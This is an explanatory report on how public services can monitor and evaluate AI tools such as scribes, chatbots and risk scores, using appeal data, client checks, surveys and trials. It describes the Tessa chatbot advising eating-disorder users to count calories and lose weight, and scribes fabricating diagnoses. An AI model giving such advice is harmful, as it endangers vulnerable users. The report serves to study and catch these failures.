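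Lear, Freise and colleagues (2022), in *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, surveyed 445 users of a British records portal. Only 41% said they definitely understood the information in it, and one said the portal did not work with a screen reader. About 18% had noticed errors. Native English speakers had 3.45 times the odds of wanting to flag an error to a health professional, but because the survey included so few non-native speakers, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 10.8. Two-thirds of respondents had a degree, so the survey probably understates other patients' difficulties.

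*Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record* (Bärkås, Kharko and colleagues, 2023), a Swedish survey, found that about 42% of patients who had noticed an error or omission took no action. Patients who had received mental health care were more likely than others to have found errors (51% compared with 36%). This may be partly because they read their records more often, so even the number of errors patients find does not directly measure how accurate the records are.

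People also rarely complain about poor care in general. For Healthwatch England's *A pain to complain* (2025), YouGov polled 2,650 adults who had experienced poor NHS care in the previous year. Of these, 56% took no action and 9% made a formal complaint. Among those who did not complain, 34% believed the NHS would not use their complaint to improve services. Healthwatch Coventry's *NHS complaints system lets people down, new research warns* (2025) reports that 20% were scared complaining would affect their treatment. A parent under investigation has more to lose than most patients, because the person who wrote the note may also advise on whether the child can stay at home.

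Healthwatch England wants NHS bodies to record complainants' gender, ethnicity and disability. NHS bodies could then see which groups rarely complain, but not why. If disabled people are 20% of a hospital's patients and make 5% of its complaints, they may have had fewer problems or may have found it harder to complain. The hospital would have to check a sample of disabled patients' records to find out.

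### What an appeal rate measures

An appeal is a request for an organisation or an outside body to reconsider a decision. People who appeal are a selected group, so the success rate of appeals does not measure how often decisions overall were wrong.

American health insurers publish unusually detailed figures on denials and appeals. They require prior authorisation for some treatments, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives them. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers private plans for people in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. In 2024 these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were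 appealed.

About 380,000 denials were reversed on appeal. That is four-fifths of the appeals, but only 9% of the denials and 0.7% of all decisions. About 3.6 million denials were never appealed. If every appeal reached the right result, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed ones were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

The latest figures cover 2025 and come from the largest insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports these averages for non-urgent requests:

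| Type of insurance | Requests denied | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes | 14% | 47% |
| Plans bought on the federal insurance marketplace | 18% | 43% |

These percentages cover decisions by both people and automated systems. Insurers increasingly use AI to process requests, but they do not have to report which decisions involved it, so none of these figures is an error rate for AI. The drop from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage also does not show that the original decisions improved. The 2024 figure covers all the insurers and counts partial reversals, while the 2025 figure is an average for non-urgent requests at the largest insurers.

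Insurers may reverse a denial because the first decision was wrong or because the doctor has since sent a missing document. The appeal process also affects the result. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. This may encourage the insurer to examine appeals more closely and so reverse more denials itself. The other two types of plan don't automatically send rejected appeals to an independent reviewer.

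Appeals are even rarer when insurers refuse to pay for care patients have already received. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million denied claims from providers in the insurers' own networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these, or roughly three in every 1,000, and insurers upheld the denial in 66% of appeals. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and people who don't know about that right are unlikely to use it even when a denial is wrong.

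A council or insurer can learn much more if it also reviews refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose an agency uses a tool to help decide on applications for home care and refuses 1,000 of them. Applicants appeal 100 refusals and win 80 of the appeals. Reviewers check a random 100 of the other 900 refusals and find that 10 were wrong, which suggests that about 90 of the 900 were wrong. The estimated share of wrong refusals is 170 in 1,000, or 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 24%. The agency should offer care to the 10 people whom the reviewers found were wrongly refused, and it has good reason to look for the other 80 or so among the 800 refusals not yet reviewed.

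The agency would also have to record whether the tool recommended each refusal. Otherwise it could not tell whether the errors came from the tool or the staff. Since people rarely appeal against a decision in their favour, it would have to check a separate sample of approvals to find any that were wrong.

### Showing clients the summary

An organisation can ask every client to check the summary rather than wait for complaints. A social worker could go through the main points at the end of a meeting, or send the summary the next day and ask the client to confirm it.

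Suppose 80% of clients take part, half of the participants with a faulty summary notice the error, and three-quarters of those who notice it mention it. Clients would then check 160 of 200 faulty summaries, notice the errors in 80 and mention 60 of them. These figures are also invented, but even if the real ones were much lower, the council would hear about far more than three errors. It could also correct them before anyone relied on the record.

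Patients who read their notes can find errors in them, although most of the evidence predates AI scribes. In *What Patients Value About Reading Visit Notes*, patients who used a feedback tool said they valued being able to confirm that a note was accurate and to catch errors. In the survey by Lear and colleagues, 61% of respondents wanted to be able to flag errors to a health professional. Patients also find errors that would be hard to detect from a recording. Bell and colleagues classified 356 mistakes that patients had described as very serious. In 24 of these, patients objected to the record of a physical examination, sometimes because it had never happened, and in 23 they found notes about somebody else.

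How an organisation asks for feedback greatly affects how much it receives. Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund (2026), in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, studied a function that let Swedish patients comment on notes in their online record from 2015 to 2021. In the Uppsala region, which has about 400,000 inhabitants, patients could share these comments with staff, but only 659 people did so in six years. They had to find an administration page and switch the function on each time they logged in, and the health service hardly advertised it.

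Of the 1,655 comments with meaningful content, 590 (36%) disagreed with the record or pointed out a gap or an inaccuracy, such as a note that named the right foot instead of the left. More than half were unrelated to the content of the note. Patients asked for medication, reported new symptoms and, in some cases, mentioned suicidal thoughts. Staff had no legal duty to read the comments, although some patients addressed their doctor by name and evidently expected an answer. A service that invites corrections also has to make someone responsible for reading them. Hagström and colleagues recommend building the comment function into the pages that patients already use, and separating comments about the record from other requests.

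Clients' corrections can also be wrong. Clients can misremember a conversation, and a parent accused of hurting a child may dispute a true statement. Reviewers should check the disputed passage against the recording if there is one; otherwise, the record can include both accounts. Clients may also agree with a summary just to end the meeting, so "Is there anything here you didn't say, or anything important missing?" is a better question than "Are you happy with this?".

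The council can estimate what share of errors clients catch by comparing their corrections with its monthly sample. If reviewers find 20 errors in summaries that clients have already checked, and clients had pointed out 6 of them, clients catch about 30% of errors. The council should calculate this rate separately for meetings with an interpreter, where the rate may be much lower.

### Surveys and satisfaction scores

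Checking every summary may take too long, and it does not show what happened later. Services can use a short survey to ask a random sample of clients whether the promised visit took place, whether anything in the record was wrong, and whether they had to repeat information they had already given.

The main problem is that many people do not reply. Suppose a hospital invites 200 randomly chosen patients, 60 reply and 12 of those report an error. The rate among respondents is 20%, but the share of all 200 who would have reported an error could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others had found one, to 76%, if they all had. In a real survey by Bell and colleagues, about 22% of the invited patients responded. To see whether non-respondents differ, the hospital could phone a random 30 of them, with an interpreter where necessary.

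Satisfaction scores are a poor substitute for asking patients specifically about accuracy. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot at an American medical group, patient satisfaction scores did not change after doctors began using an AI scribe, although it occasionally fabricated or omitted information. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* reports that most patients found a scribe helpful and wanted their clinician to use it again. But the survey had no question specifically about accuracy, its response rate is unknown, and most respondents were 70 or older.

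Patients usually rate an appointment before they have read the record, if they ever read it. They are judging whether the doctor listened, and an AI scribe may well improve their ratings by letting the doctor look up from the keyboard. The average rating hardly moves even when some patients notice errors. Suppose 1,000 patients rate their appointment out of ten. Fifty have an error in their summary, and ten of them notice it and give four points less. The average falls by 0.04. If another 100 patients each give one point more because the doctor paid them more attention, the average rises by 0.06 overall.

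### Advocates and client panels

Some people will not answer a survey from the organisation that controls their care. An independent advocate can interview them without passing on their names, and can help people who find forms or phone calls difficult. Healthwatch England's research began with errors that patients had reported to local Healthwatch branches, which is some evidence for using an independent body. However, Healthwatch England says councils' budgets for NHS complaints advocacy have fallen by more than 20% in a decade, so a council that plans to rely on advocates may have to pay for more of their time.

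Advocates hear mostly from people with problems, so their interviews cannot provide an error rate. The interviews are more useful for learning why a group with reason to complain does not. If three parents tell an advocate that they would never challenge a social worker's notes, the council knows that a lack of complaints does not show the notes are accurate.

A client panel meets regularly to look at how a tool works and what has gone wrong. Panels can influence whether a tool is used. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients, for example, opposed a fraud-detection model before the city piloted it. In monitoring, a panel could help decide which errors are serious. For instance, one Swedish patient was very upset by a note that described them as indecisive. A reviewer might treat the wording as a matter of style, but a panel might point out that it could lead the next doctor to take the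 patient less seriously.

There is little evidence on how many errors panels find. Panel members have time to attend and are willing to speak in public, so they may not resemble the clients who are least likely to complain. Showing the panel anonymised examples from a random sample would at least keep the discussion from depending entirely on members' own experiences.

### Reading chatbot conversations

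Staff don't see a client's conversation with a chatbot unless someone decides to read it. In the United States, for example, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered a chatbot called Tessa, which researchers had designed to give people approved material on body image and eating disorders. In May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, wrote on Instagram that Tessa had advised her to count calories and try to lose one to two pounds a week. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA withdrew Tessa soon afterwards.

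The company that ran Tessa had added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change, while the company said its contract covered the change. The fault came to light only after a user, Maxwell, described it publicly. She knew the advice was harmful and had followers who would listen to her. A person in the middle of an eating disorder might have welcomed advice on losing weight. The users in most danger may therefore have been the least likely to complain, and they could have given the chatbot a high satisfaction score.

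A random sample of conversations can find common faults but may miss rare ones. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10 of 5,000 conversations, reviewers who read a random 100 have only an 18% chance of seeing any of them. Reviewers should also search for sensitive topics. If the 10 dangerous conversations are among 50 that mention weight loss, reviewers can read all 50 in a day or two. But a search finds only problems that somebody has thought of, so reviewers still need the random sample.

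For chatbots that handle requests, reviewers also have to find out what happened after the conversation. The conversation with the WhatsApp receptionist would look complete to anyone who read only its final status, so someone would have to check whether the patient got an appointment, or ask the patient. The service should tell users that staff may read their conversations and, where possible, remove names before reviewers see them.

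### Closing the loop

When a client reports an error, the organisation has to correct the record, trace any copies, look for the same fault elsewhere and tell the client what it has done.

NHS England tells patients that staff who use an AI scribe are responsible for keeping the information in the record correct. When staff correct an error, the new entry should state what changed, when and why. If they just delete a false diagnosis, later readers may not understand why a doctor ordered certain tests. But the old version should not remain where a busy reader could mistake it for the current one.

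Staff who correct a false diagnosis should also trace its copies. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool's false diagnosis of diabetes had entered an NHS patient's record, and the patient was then invited to diabetes screening. Correcting the GP's note would not automatically have removed the patient from the screening list. For the demyelination error, staff would have to check the patient's letter, any referrals and any later notes that repeated the diagnosis. They should send a correction to everyone who received the false information and ask them to confirm that they have acted on it.

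The scribe may have dropped "null" from other patients' results, so staff should check for the same fault elsewhere. Searching the summaries for the word would find only those where the scribe had kept it. Staff would have to find every original result that contained "null" or a similar word and compare it with its summary. If the scribe had reversed the meaning of 3 out of 40 such results, staff would have three more records to correct, for patients who had not complained. They should also tell the supplier about the fault, because other organisations may use the same version of the scribe.

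The service should tell the client what was wrong, who received the false information and what has changed. The three patients who did not complain need the same explanation, since they may have made decisions based on a false diagnosis. The service also needs to reply quickly. According to Healthwatch England, regional NHS bodies took an average of 54 working days to answer the complaints they handled, and 56% of people who made formal complaints were unhappy with both how the NHS dealt with their case and the result.

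The organisation can keep these cases in the same log as staff incident reports and record the date it completed each step. If it corrected 30 records last year but traced copies for only 12, false statements from up to 18 records may still be in use elsewhere.

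## Testing whether the tool achieves its purpose

A council can correct every error clients report and still not know whether its AI scribe was worth buying. It bought the scribe so that staff could spend more time with families, and neither error rates nor complaints measure that. Councils' own evaluations mostly measure only efficiency, so they don't show it either.

### From a draft note to better care

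The scribe drafts a note, so the social worker spends less time writing. The social worker then spends the saved time with families, who get better care. Any of these steps can fail, so the council needs to measure each one.

| Link | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Staff use the scribe | Share of meetings recorded |
| Notes take less time | Minutes spent writing and checking each note |
| Families get the time saved | Minutes of contact per family each week |
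| Care improves | Share of families who receive the support in their plan on time |

A simple calculation before launch can show that a target cannot be met. Each social worker has 16 families, so giving each family ten more minutes a week takes 160 minutes. If checking drafts takes 100 of the 180 minutes that the scribe saves, only 80 are left, or five per family, even if the social worker spends none of that time on emails. The council would have to reduce the checking, which has its own risks, or lower the target.

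Measuring every link also helps to explain a disappointing result, which matters because different causes need different solutions. If contact time hasn't risen, for example, staff may have stopped using the scribe, checking its output may take longer than expected, or managers may have given each worker more families.

### What would have happened without the tool

Contact time might have changed even without the scribe. The council could check this by giving the scribe to half of its teams first and comparing the average weekly contact per family in the two halves.

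| | Before launch | After launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with the scribe | 34 minutes | 37 minutes | +3 |
| Teams without it | 32 minutes | 36 minutes | +4 |

A before-and-after comparison suggests that the scribe added three minutes of contact. Comparing teams with and without the scribe after launch suggests that it added one. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the change in the teams without the scribe from the change in the teams with it, and gives an effect of minus one minute. Contact rose in both groups, perhaps because referrals fell, but it rose slightly less in the teams with the scribe.

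| Design | Error it removes | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Lasting differences between teams | Anything else that changed at the same time |
| Users against non-users | Changes that affect everyone | Differences between those who use the tool and those who don't |
| Difference-in-differences | Both of the above | Groups that were already moving apart |
| Staggered roll-out | A single event that coincides with the launch | Managers choosing keen teams to start first |
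| Randomised trial | Systematic differences between groups | Chance, and effects that spill over between groups |

Difference-in-differences relies on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Nobody can check this directly, but several months of data from before the tool's introduction would show whether the groups had been changing at the same rate.

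In a staggered roll-out, teams start in different months, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. This suits a council that has already decided to give everyone the scribe, especially if it draws the starting order at random. The analysis can go wrong if the benefit grows over time. Suppose the scribe adds two minutes of contact in a team's first quarter and six by its second. When the late teams start, their contact rises by two minutes, while the early teams' contact rises by another four. An analyst who used the early teams as the comparison would conclude that the scribe had reduced the late teams' contact by two minutes. Comparing teams that have just started only with those that have not yet started avoids this error.

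A randomised trial can be fairly small if the outcome is common and easy to measure. If weekly contact varies between families with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, detecting a ten-minute difference requires about 141 families in each group. If contact times are slightly correlated among families with the same social worker (a correlation of 0.05), each group needs 247 families, or 16 social workers. Rare outcomes, such as a child's injury, require thousands of families.

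Occasionally a technical accident creates a comparison group. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies an American county where access to a child-protection score varied because of a constraint in the case management system. Such a comparison is fair only if the constraint was unrelated to how serious the cases were.

### Whether the time saved by scribes reached patients

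Many scribe studies use the weaker designs. For *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, digital health leaders at six American health systems recruited volunteers and surveyed them before and after 30 days with a scribe. Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% among 263 clinicians, according to HealthDay's *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Linked to Reduction in Burnout*. Some of that fall may be real, but volunteers often hope a new tool will help, and those who sign up exhausted tend to feel better a month later anyway.

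Comparing users with non-users can mislead if they or their patients differ in other ways. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, physicians used a scribe in 18.2% of 10,344 emergency visits, and those patients had a median age of 38, compared with 41 for the rest. Younger patients often have shorter histories, so their notes might have been quicker to write even without the scribe. UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection* describes a study that matched scribe users to non-users with similar specialties, clinic volumes and record-keeping habits, and found that users spent 8.5% less time in the electronic record. Matching accounts for differences that the hospital has recorded, but probably not for clinicians' enthusiasm for technology.

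*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes a larger difference-in-differences study at five American academic institutions. The study found that clinicians with a scribe spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record for every eight hours of scheduled appointments and saw 0.49 more patients a week. A clinician with 24 scheduled hours a week would save about 40 minutes a week. If an appointment takes 20 minutes, the extra patients would take up about ten of those minutes.

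It isn't clear what happened to the other 30. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that after-hours work in the record did not change significantly, and leaves the use of the saved time to further research. The study did not assess clinical outcomes or the quality of the notes, according to ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026). An extra appointment every two weeks helps someone on a waiting list, but it gives no more time to patients who already had an appointment.

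In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observers timed consultations before and after GPs started using a scribe. Documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation, but the total length of consultations did not change. The GPs may therefore have spent the saved time talking to patients or examining them. However, patients' ratings of the experience stayed the same, and neither patients nor GPs thought communication had improved. The notes also became longer, with more signs and plans but fewer symptoms.

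The trial of two AI scribes with 238 physicians was randomised, so it provides better evidence about cause. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports its results for Microsoft's DAX and for Nabla on the Mini-Z, a questionnaire about burnout and working conditions. DAX users' scores improved by 2.83 points relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.37) and Nabla users' by 2.69 (1.14 to 4.23), a difference too small to be a reason to prefer either product. DAX also reduced physicians' ratings of their task load. Physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers. These results are directly relevant to a practice that wanted less exhausted doctors, but they don't show whether doctors gained more time with patients.

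*Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (Patient Safety Learning, 2026) summarises a hospital study published in September. The study measured documentation time, note quality, and the experience of clinicians and patients across several sites and professions. It concluded that the scribe reduced the burden of documentation. It did not measure whether patients recovered sooner or received the right treatment. The study used a before-and-after design, so new staff or a quieter season could also have contributed to the results.

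Reviews suggest that digital scribes save time, but the amount varies widely. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies, 14 of which together showed a moderate reduction in documentation workload. The effects differed considerably between studies, and the methods were generally weak. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* screened 1,450 studies and found six that measured effects in real use. Documentation time fell, burnout and patient satisfaction did not change significantly, and few of the studies examined the quality of care. There is still little evidence that the time saved leads to better care for patients.

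### Child injuries in Colorado

Two American trials of child-protection scores went further by following what happened to the children. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a score in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The teams investigated about 30% of reports.

The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted the chance that a child would go into foster care within two years. It used past records, which staff could look up themselves, but not the new allegation. Over 17 months, the researchers randomly assigned households so that teams could see the score for some but not others. Families who came back kept their original assignment, which prevented the comparison group from gradually receiving the tool. The trial included 4,681 children. When the score was available, staff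 wrote it down at least 73% of the time.

The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the first report. Their index combined six measures, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs.

| Outcome | Without the score | With the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | 13.2 (21% fewer) | 0.068 |
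| Combined harm index | 0 | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.004 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% fewer injuries to 2% more.

Staff did not achieve this by following the score. Investigation rates were roughly the same for low-scoring and high-scoring children, with or without the tool, and the total number of investigations did not change. But staff seem to have made better choices about which children to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, although this result was borderline (a decrease of 0.06 standard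 deviations, with a standard error of 0.033).

Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Teams that could see the score were more likely to mention siblings, custody and timing in their notes. Almost all the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. There are also good reasons not to investigate every child with a high score. Many already had an open case, and the county had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

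A dashboard that tracked agreement with the score would not have shown any of this. Suppose it treated the top 30% of scores as recommendations to investigate. If staff investigated 30% of children at every score, they would agree with the recommendation 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), the same as if they had chosen children at random. The figure would be about 58% whether or not staff could see the score. A manager would reasonably conclude that staff were ignoring the tool, then scrap it or order them to follow it.

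Requiring staff to follow the score would probably have helped little. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate later suffered harm about 0.6 standard deviations above the average. With the tool, the figure was only 0.1, because staff had already picked out more of the children in danger. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the score alone had made the decisions. Even under assumptions that favoured the score, children would have done no better than when staff used it as they saw fit. They could not check this estimate in a trial because state law made it impossible to test an algorithm without human decisions.

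The trial's main weakness is that much of its evidence is borderline. All six measures showed less harm, but none was significant at the usual 5% level on its own. The researchers had specified the six measures in advance, but not the index that combined them or the comparison of the worst 1%. Counting distinct hospital visits instead of using the index gives a 13% reduction with a p-value of 0.10.

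Earlier versions of the paper also contained errors. One reported a highly significant reduction in disparities between groups of children because a statistical command mishandled the data. After the correction, the estimated reductions were still large but could be due to chance. Another draft included 544 children whose cases went to an overflow group that never opened the tool, which created a misleading pattern in how staff responded to scores. The researchers, to their credit, explain both corrections, but such changes are a good reason to check whether the result holds elsewhere.

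It seems unlikely that there were fewer hospital visits because frightened families stayed away, since the overall number of visits did not fall significantly. Neither new reports about the same children nor removals from home changed significantly, which is harder to explain. The trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. Grimon and Mills argue that new reports are a noisy measure because they depend on who is watching the family. Reports from the police fell by 12.5% and those from schools rose by 7.6%, but both changes could be due to chance.

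Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, supported the study, and her research centre supplied the scores and the random assignments. She is not an author, and the hospital data came from elsewhere. The results may also not apply to more diverse places. Only 170 of the children were Black, too few for firm conclusions about racial disparities.

### Foster care placements in Northampton County

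*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny saw a risk score alongside the usual records for some cases. With the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, and little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, although a trial with few children from a minority group could miss a substantial difference.

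| | Colorado | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff act more on high scores? | No | Yes |
| What a manager would infer from agreement alone | Staff ignore the tool | The tool works |
| What happened to the children | Fewer injury admissions | More placements and services, fewer later reports |

In Northampton, the manager would have been right that the tool changed decisions. But staff agreement with the tool would have risen just as much if they had trusted a useless score and the additional placements had been mistakes. The fall in later reports suggests that children benefited.

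A fall in later reports is weaker evidence of safety than a fall in injuries. A teacher or neighbour has less to report about a home once the child no longer lives there, so reports can fall after a placement that wasn't needed. Services could also bring more professionals into a home, which might increase reports even if the child is safer. Removal can also traumatise both child and parents, and a count of later reports does not include that harm. Someone who thinks the county already removed too many children could accept every result of the trial and still oppose the tool. To settle this, researchers would have to follow the children whose placement depended on the score and measure their health, schooling and contact with their families over several years.

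### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

Allegheny County started using its screening tool in August 2016 without a randomised trial, so researchers have had to evaluate it by comparing periods and types of case. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) acknowledges that these methods are less robust than a randomised trial. The county's full report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found that the tool and the policies introduced with it may have slightly reduced one measure of accuracy.

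In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied whether the tool had changed racial disparities, using 79,725 referrals, mostly about neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate referrals involving Black children than those involving White children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among referrals with the same score, the gap had been 6.4 points and shrank by 3.1. Most of the change was in high-risk referrals, where the tool made investigation the default.

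The county might have been reducing disparities in other ways at the same time. To check whether this explained the change in removals, the researchers used a comparison group of referrals alleging abuse as Pennsylvania defines it. State law requires an investigation of all such referrals, so the tool could not affect that decision. If a general effort to treat families more equally had been responsible, the racial gap in removals should have narrowed in these cases too. After subtracting any change in the comparison group, the researchers found that the tool had reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. The simpler comparison of periods gave a similar figure.

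This comparison rules out many alternative explanations, but a change that affected only neglect cases could still be responsible. The county had also deleted the older abuse records, so the comparison has only about a year and a half of data from before the launch, which is a short period for establishing that the two kinds of case had been following parallel trends.

A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement, because staff could have narrowed it by overlooking Black children in danger or by investigating White families needlessly. The researchers report that both kinds of mistake became less common for both groups, but they judged mistakes by later removals, an imperfect proxy for harm. Injury admissions, as used in Colorado, would be a better test. The Associated Press found that families aren't allowed to know their scores, so they can't provide much of a check on the tool.

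Two of the three authors have close ties to tools of this kind. Vaithianathan is the first-named author of the tool's methodology report in Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Grimon and Mills describe Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein as leaders of a research programme on risk modelling in human services. These ties make it more valuable for researchers with no stake in the tool to repeat the study. They don't make the findings wrong, and researchers without them might not have obtained the data.

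### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare tool, Smart Check, in a live pilot before deciding whether to adopt it. The tool used 15 pieces of data to label benefit applications as worth investigating or not. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city said the tool was meant to reduce unnecessary investigations of people who were entitled to help and payments to people who were not.

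Early tests showed ethnic bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city adjusted the model to remove the bias, hired consultants, spoke to academics and chose a model whose decisions it could explain. It then stated in the register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that the model was better than staff at selecting applications to investigate.

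Neither claim held up in the pilot, which ran from April to July 2023. The model showed a different bias when it scored real applicants, and it was no more effective than the caseworkers. The correction had worked on past applications, but that did not guarantee it would work on new ones. Past applications show only how people in each group fared under earlier decisions, and a small change in who applies can undo a balance achieved on old data.

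Whether a tool is effective depends on what it replaces. Suppose caseworkers flag 200 of 1,000 applications, and 100 of those turn out to have a problem. If the city pays for a model that also flags 200 and finds 100, it will find no more problems than before and wrongly flag just as many applicants. The model's results might still look respectable on a dashboard, because half of its flags are right.

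The city had also consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project. A pilot can show whether a model finds more problems than a caseworker, but not whether a city should score people who ask for help. Some people Lighthouse spoke to thought the approach could be improved, while others thought certain uses of AI were incompatible with human rights.

The register gives September 2023 as the tool's end date, and Lighthouse reports that the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024, after spending hundreds of thousands of euros. Although the tool failed, the pilot worked well as an evaluation because it exposed the problems within four months, while staff were still checking every application that the model flagged. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the tool as out of use but still lists the advantages claimed before the pilot.

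### When operational logs can support a claim

Few councils will run a trial as large as Colorado's, but all of them have logs. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains when data collected for monitoring or compliance can show that one system performs better than another. Its main example is California's requirement that self-driving car companies report each time a test vehicle's automated system disengaged. The reports are useful records of testing, but a company that tests on quiet roads may have fewer disengagements than one that tests in a city centre, even if its cars are worse.

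Lin and colleagues identify five ways in which data can fail to match a claim. The examples below apply them to a council's scribe.

| Mismatch | Example | What the council needs |
|---|---|---|
| Construct: the data measure something else | The log shows how long a draft was open, but the claim is about time with families | Records of visits |
| Exposure: the opportunities differ | Team A reports 12 errors and Team B reports 3, but A recorded 1,200 meetings and B only 100 | Rates (1% and 3%), not counts |
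| Domain: the conditions differ | The pilot covered only meetings in English | Results from the meetings to which the claim applies |
| Capture: the recording differs | One team's software logs every edit, while another team fills in a form | The same method in both teams |
| Governance: an interested party controls the evidence | The supplier holds the logs and chooses the comparison | Open methods and access for outsiders |

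Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which the organisation first states its claim and then sets out what data would support it. An organisation that starts with the data tends to measure success by whatever is easy to obtain, such as a log of minutes saved. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether such a contract prevents bad conclusions. Lin and colleagues say that its usefulness outside driving needs more research.

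Even so, the five requirements help explain why some evidence from health and social care is stronger than the rest. Colorado's hospitals kept their records for purposes other than evaluating a risk score, but the records covered children in the same way whether or not the tool was used, included families who had moved within the state, and measured something close to the harm the county wanted to prevent. Random assignment made the comparison fair. The five-institution scribe study also used routine logs with a comparison group, so it can support a claim about time spent in the record, but not one about better care, which the logs don't measure.

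Governance is often the hardest requirement to meet, because the people who run a system usually have the best data about it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver. The company's mileage data allowed a comparison with human drivers that public crash reports could not, but the company also had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues would still let operators take part in such research, but want them to publish their definitions and methods, and want outsiders to repeat the analysis where possible. A council could include a right of access to the logs in its contract with the scribe's supplier, which is much easier to do before signing than after.

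The council also has to decide before launch what to record, because some information cannot be recovered later. It needs contact times from several months before the scribe is introduced and the date on which each team received it. It should note which meetings staff chose not to record, and why. If social workers leave the scribe off in the most difficult meetings, families in recorded meetings will appear to do better even if the scribe made no difference to them.

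## Harms that routine monitoring misses

An AI scribe can pass the council's monthly checks, attract few complaints, save staff time and still do subtle harm. Subtle harms are small in each case, delayed, spread over many people, or not recognisable as an error in any single output. For example, the scribe's summaries might be true but make women's needs sound milder than men's. A softened phrase might do no damage until a social worker relies on it a year later. The scribe might also get worse for a few clients while it improves for everyone else, and some of those few may not know that a scribe wrote about them.

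### Summaries that look acceptable one at a time

More than half of English local authorities use language models in social work, according to *AI-based gender bias could thwart care delivery, research finds* (Lepone, 2025). In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether such models describe men and women differently when their needs are identical.

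Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), began with the records of 3,046 older people receiving care in one London borough. Their needs assessments included a pen portrait, a social worker's description of the person's situation. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and removed duplicates and any that would not make sense if the person's sex were changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.

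Meta's language model Llama 3 tidied the spelling and punctuation, then rewrote each portrait with the sex swapped. For example, "Mrs Smith", an 87-year-old who could not move around her flat alone, became "Mr Smith", and "her flat" became "his flat". Software then rejected any pair whose sentences differed in length, not counting words such as "man" and "woman", which left 617 pairs.

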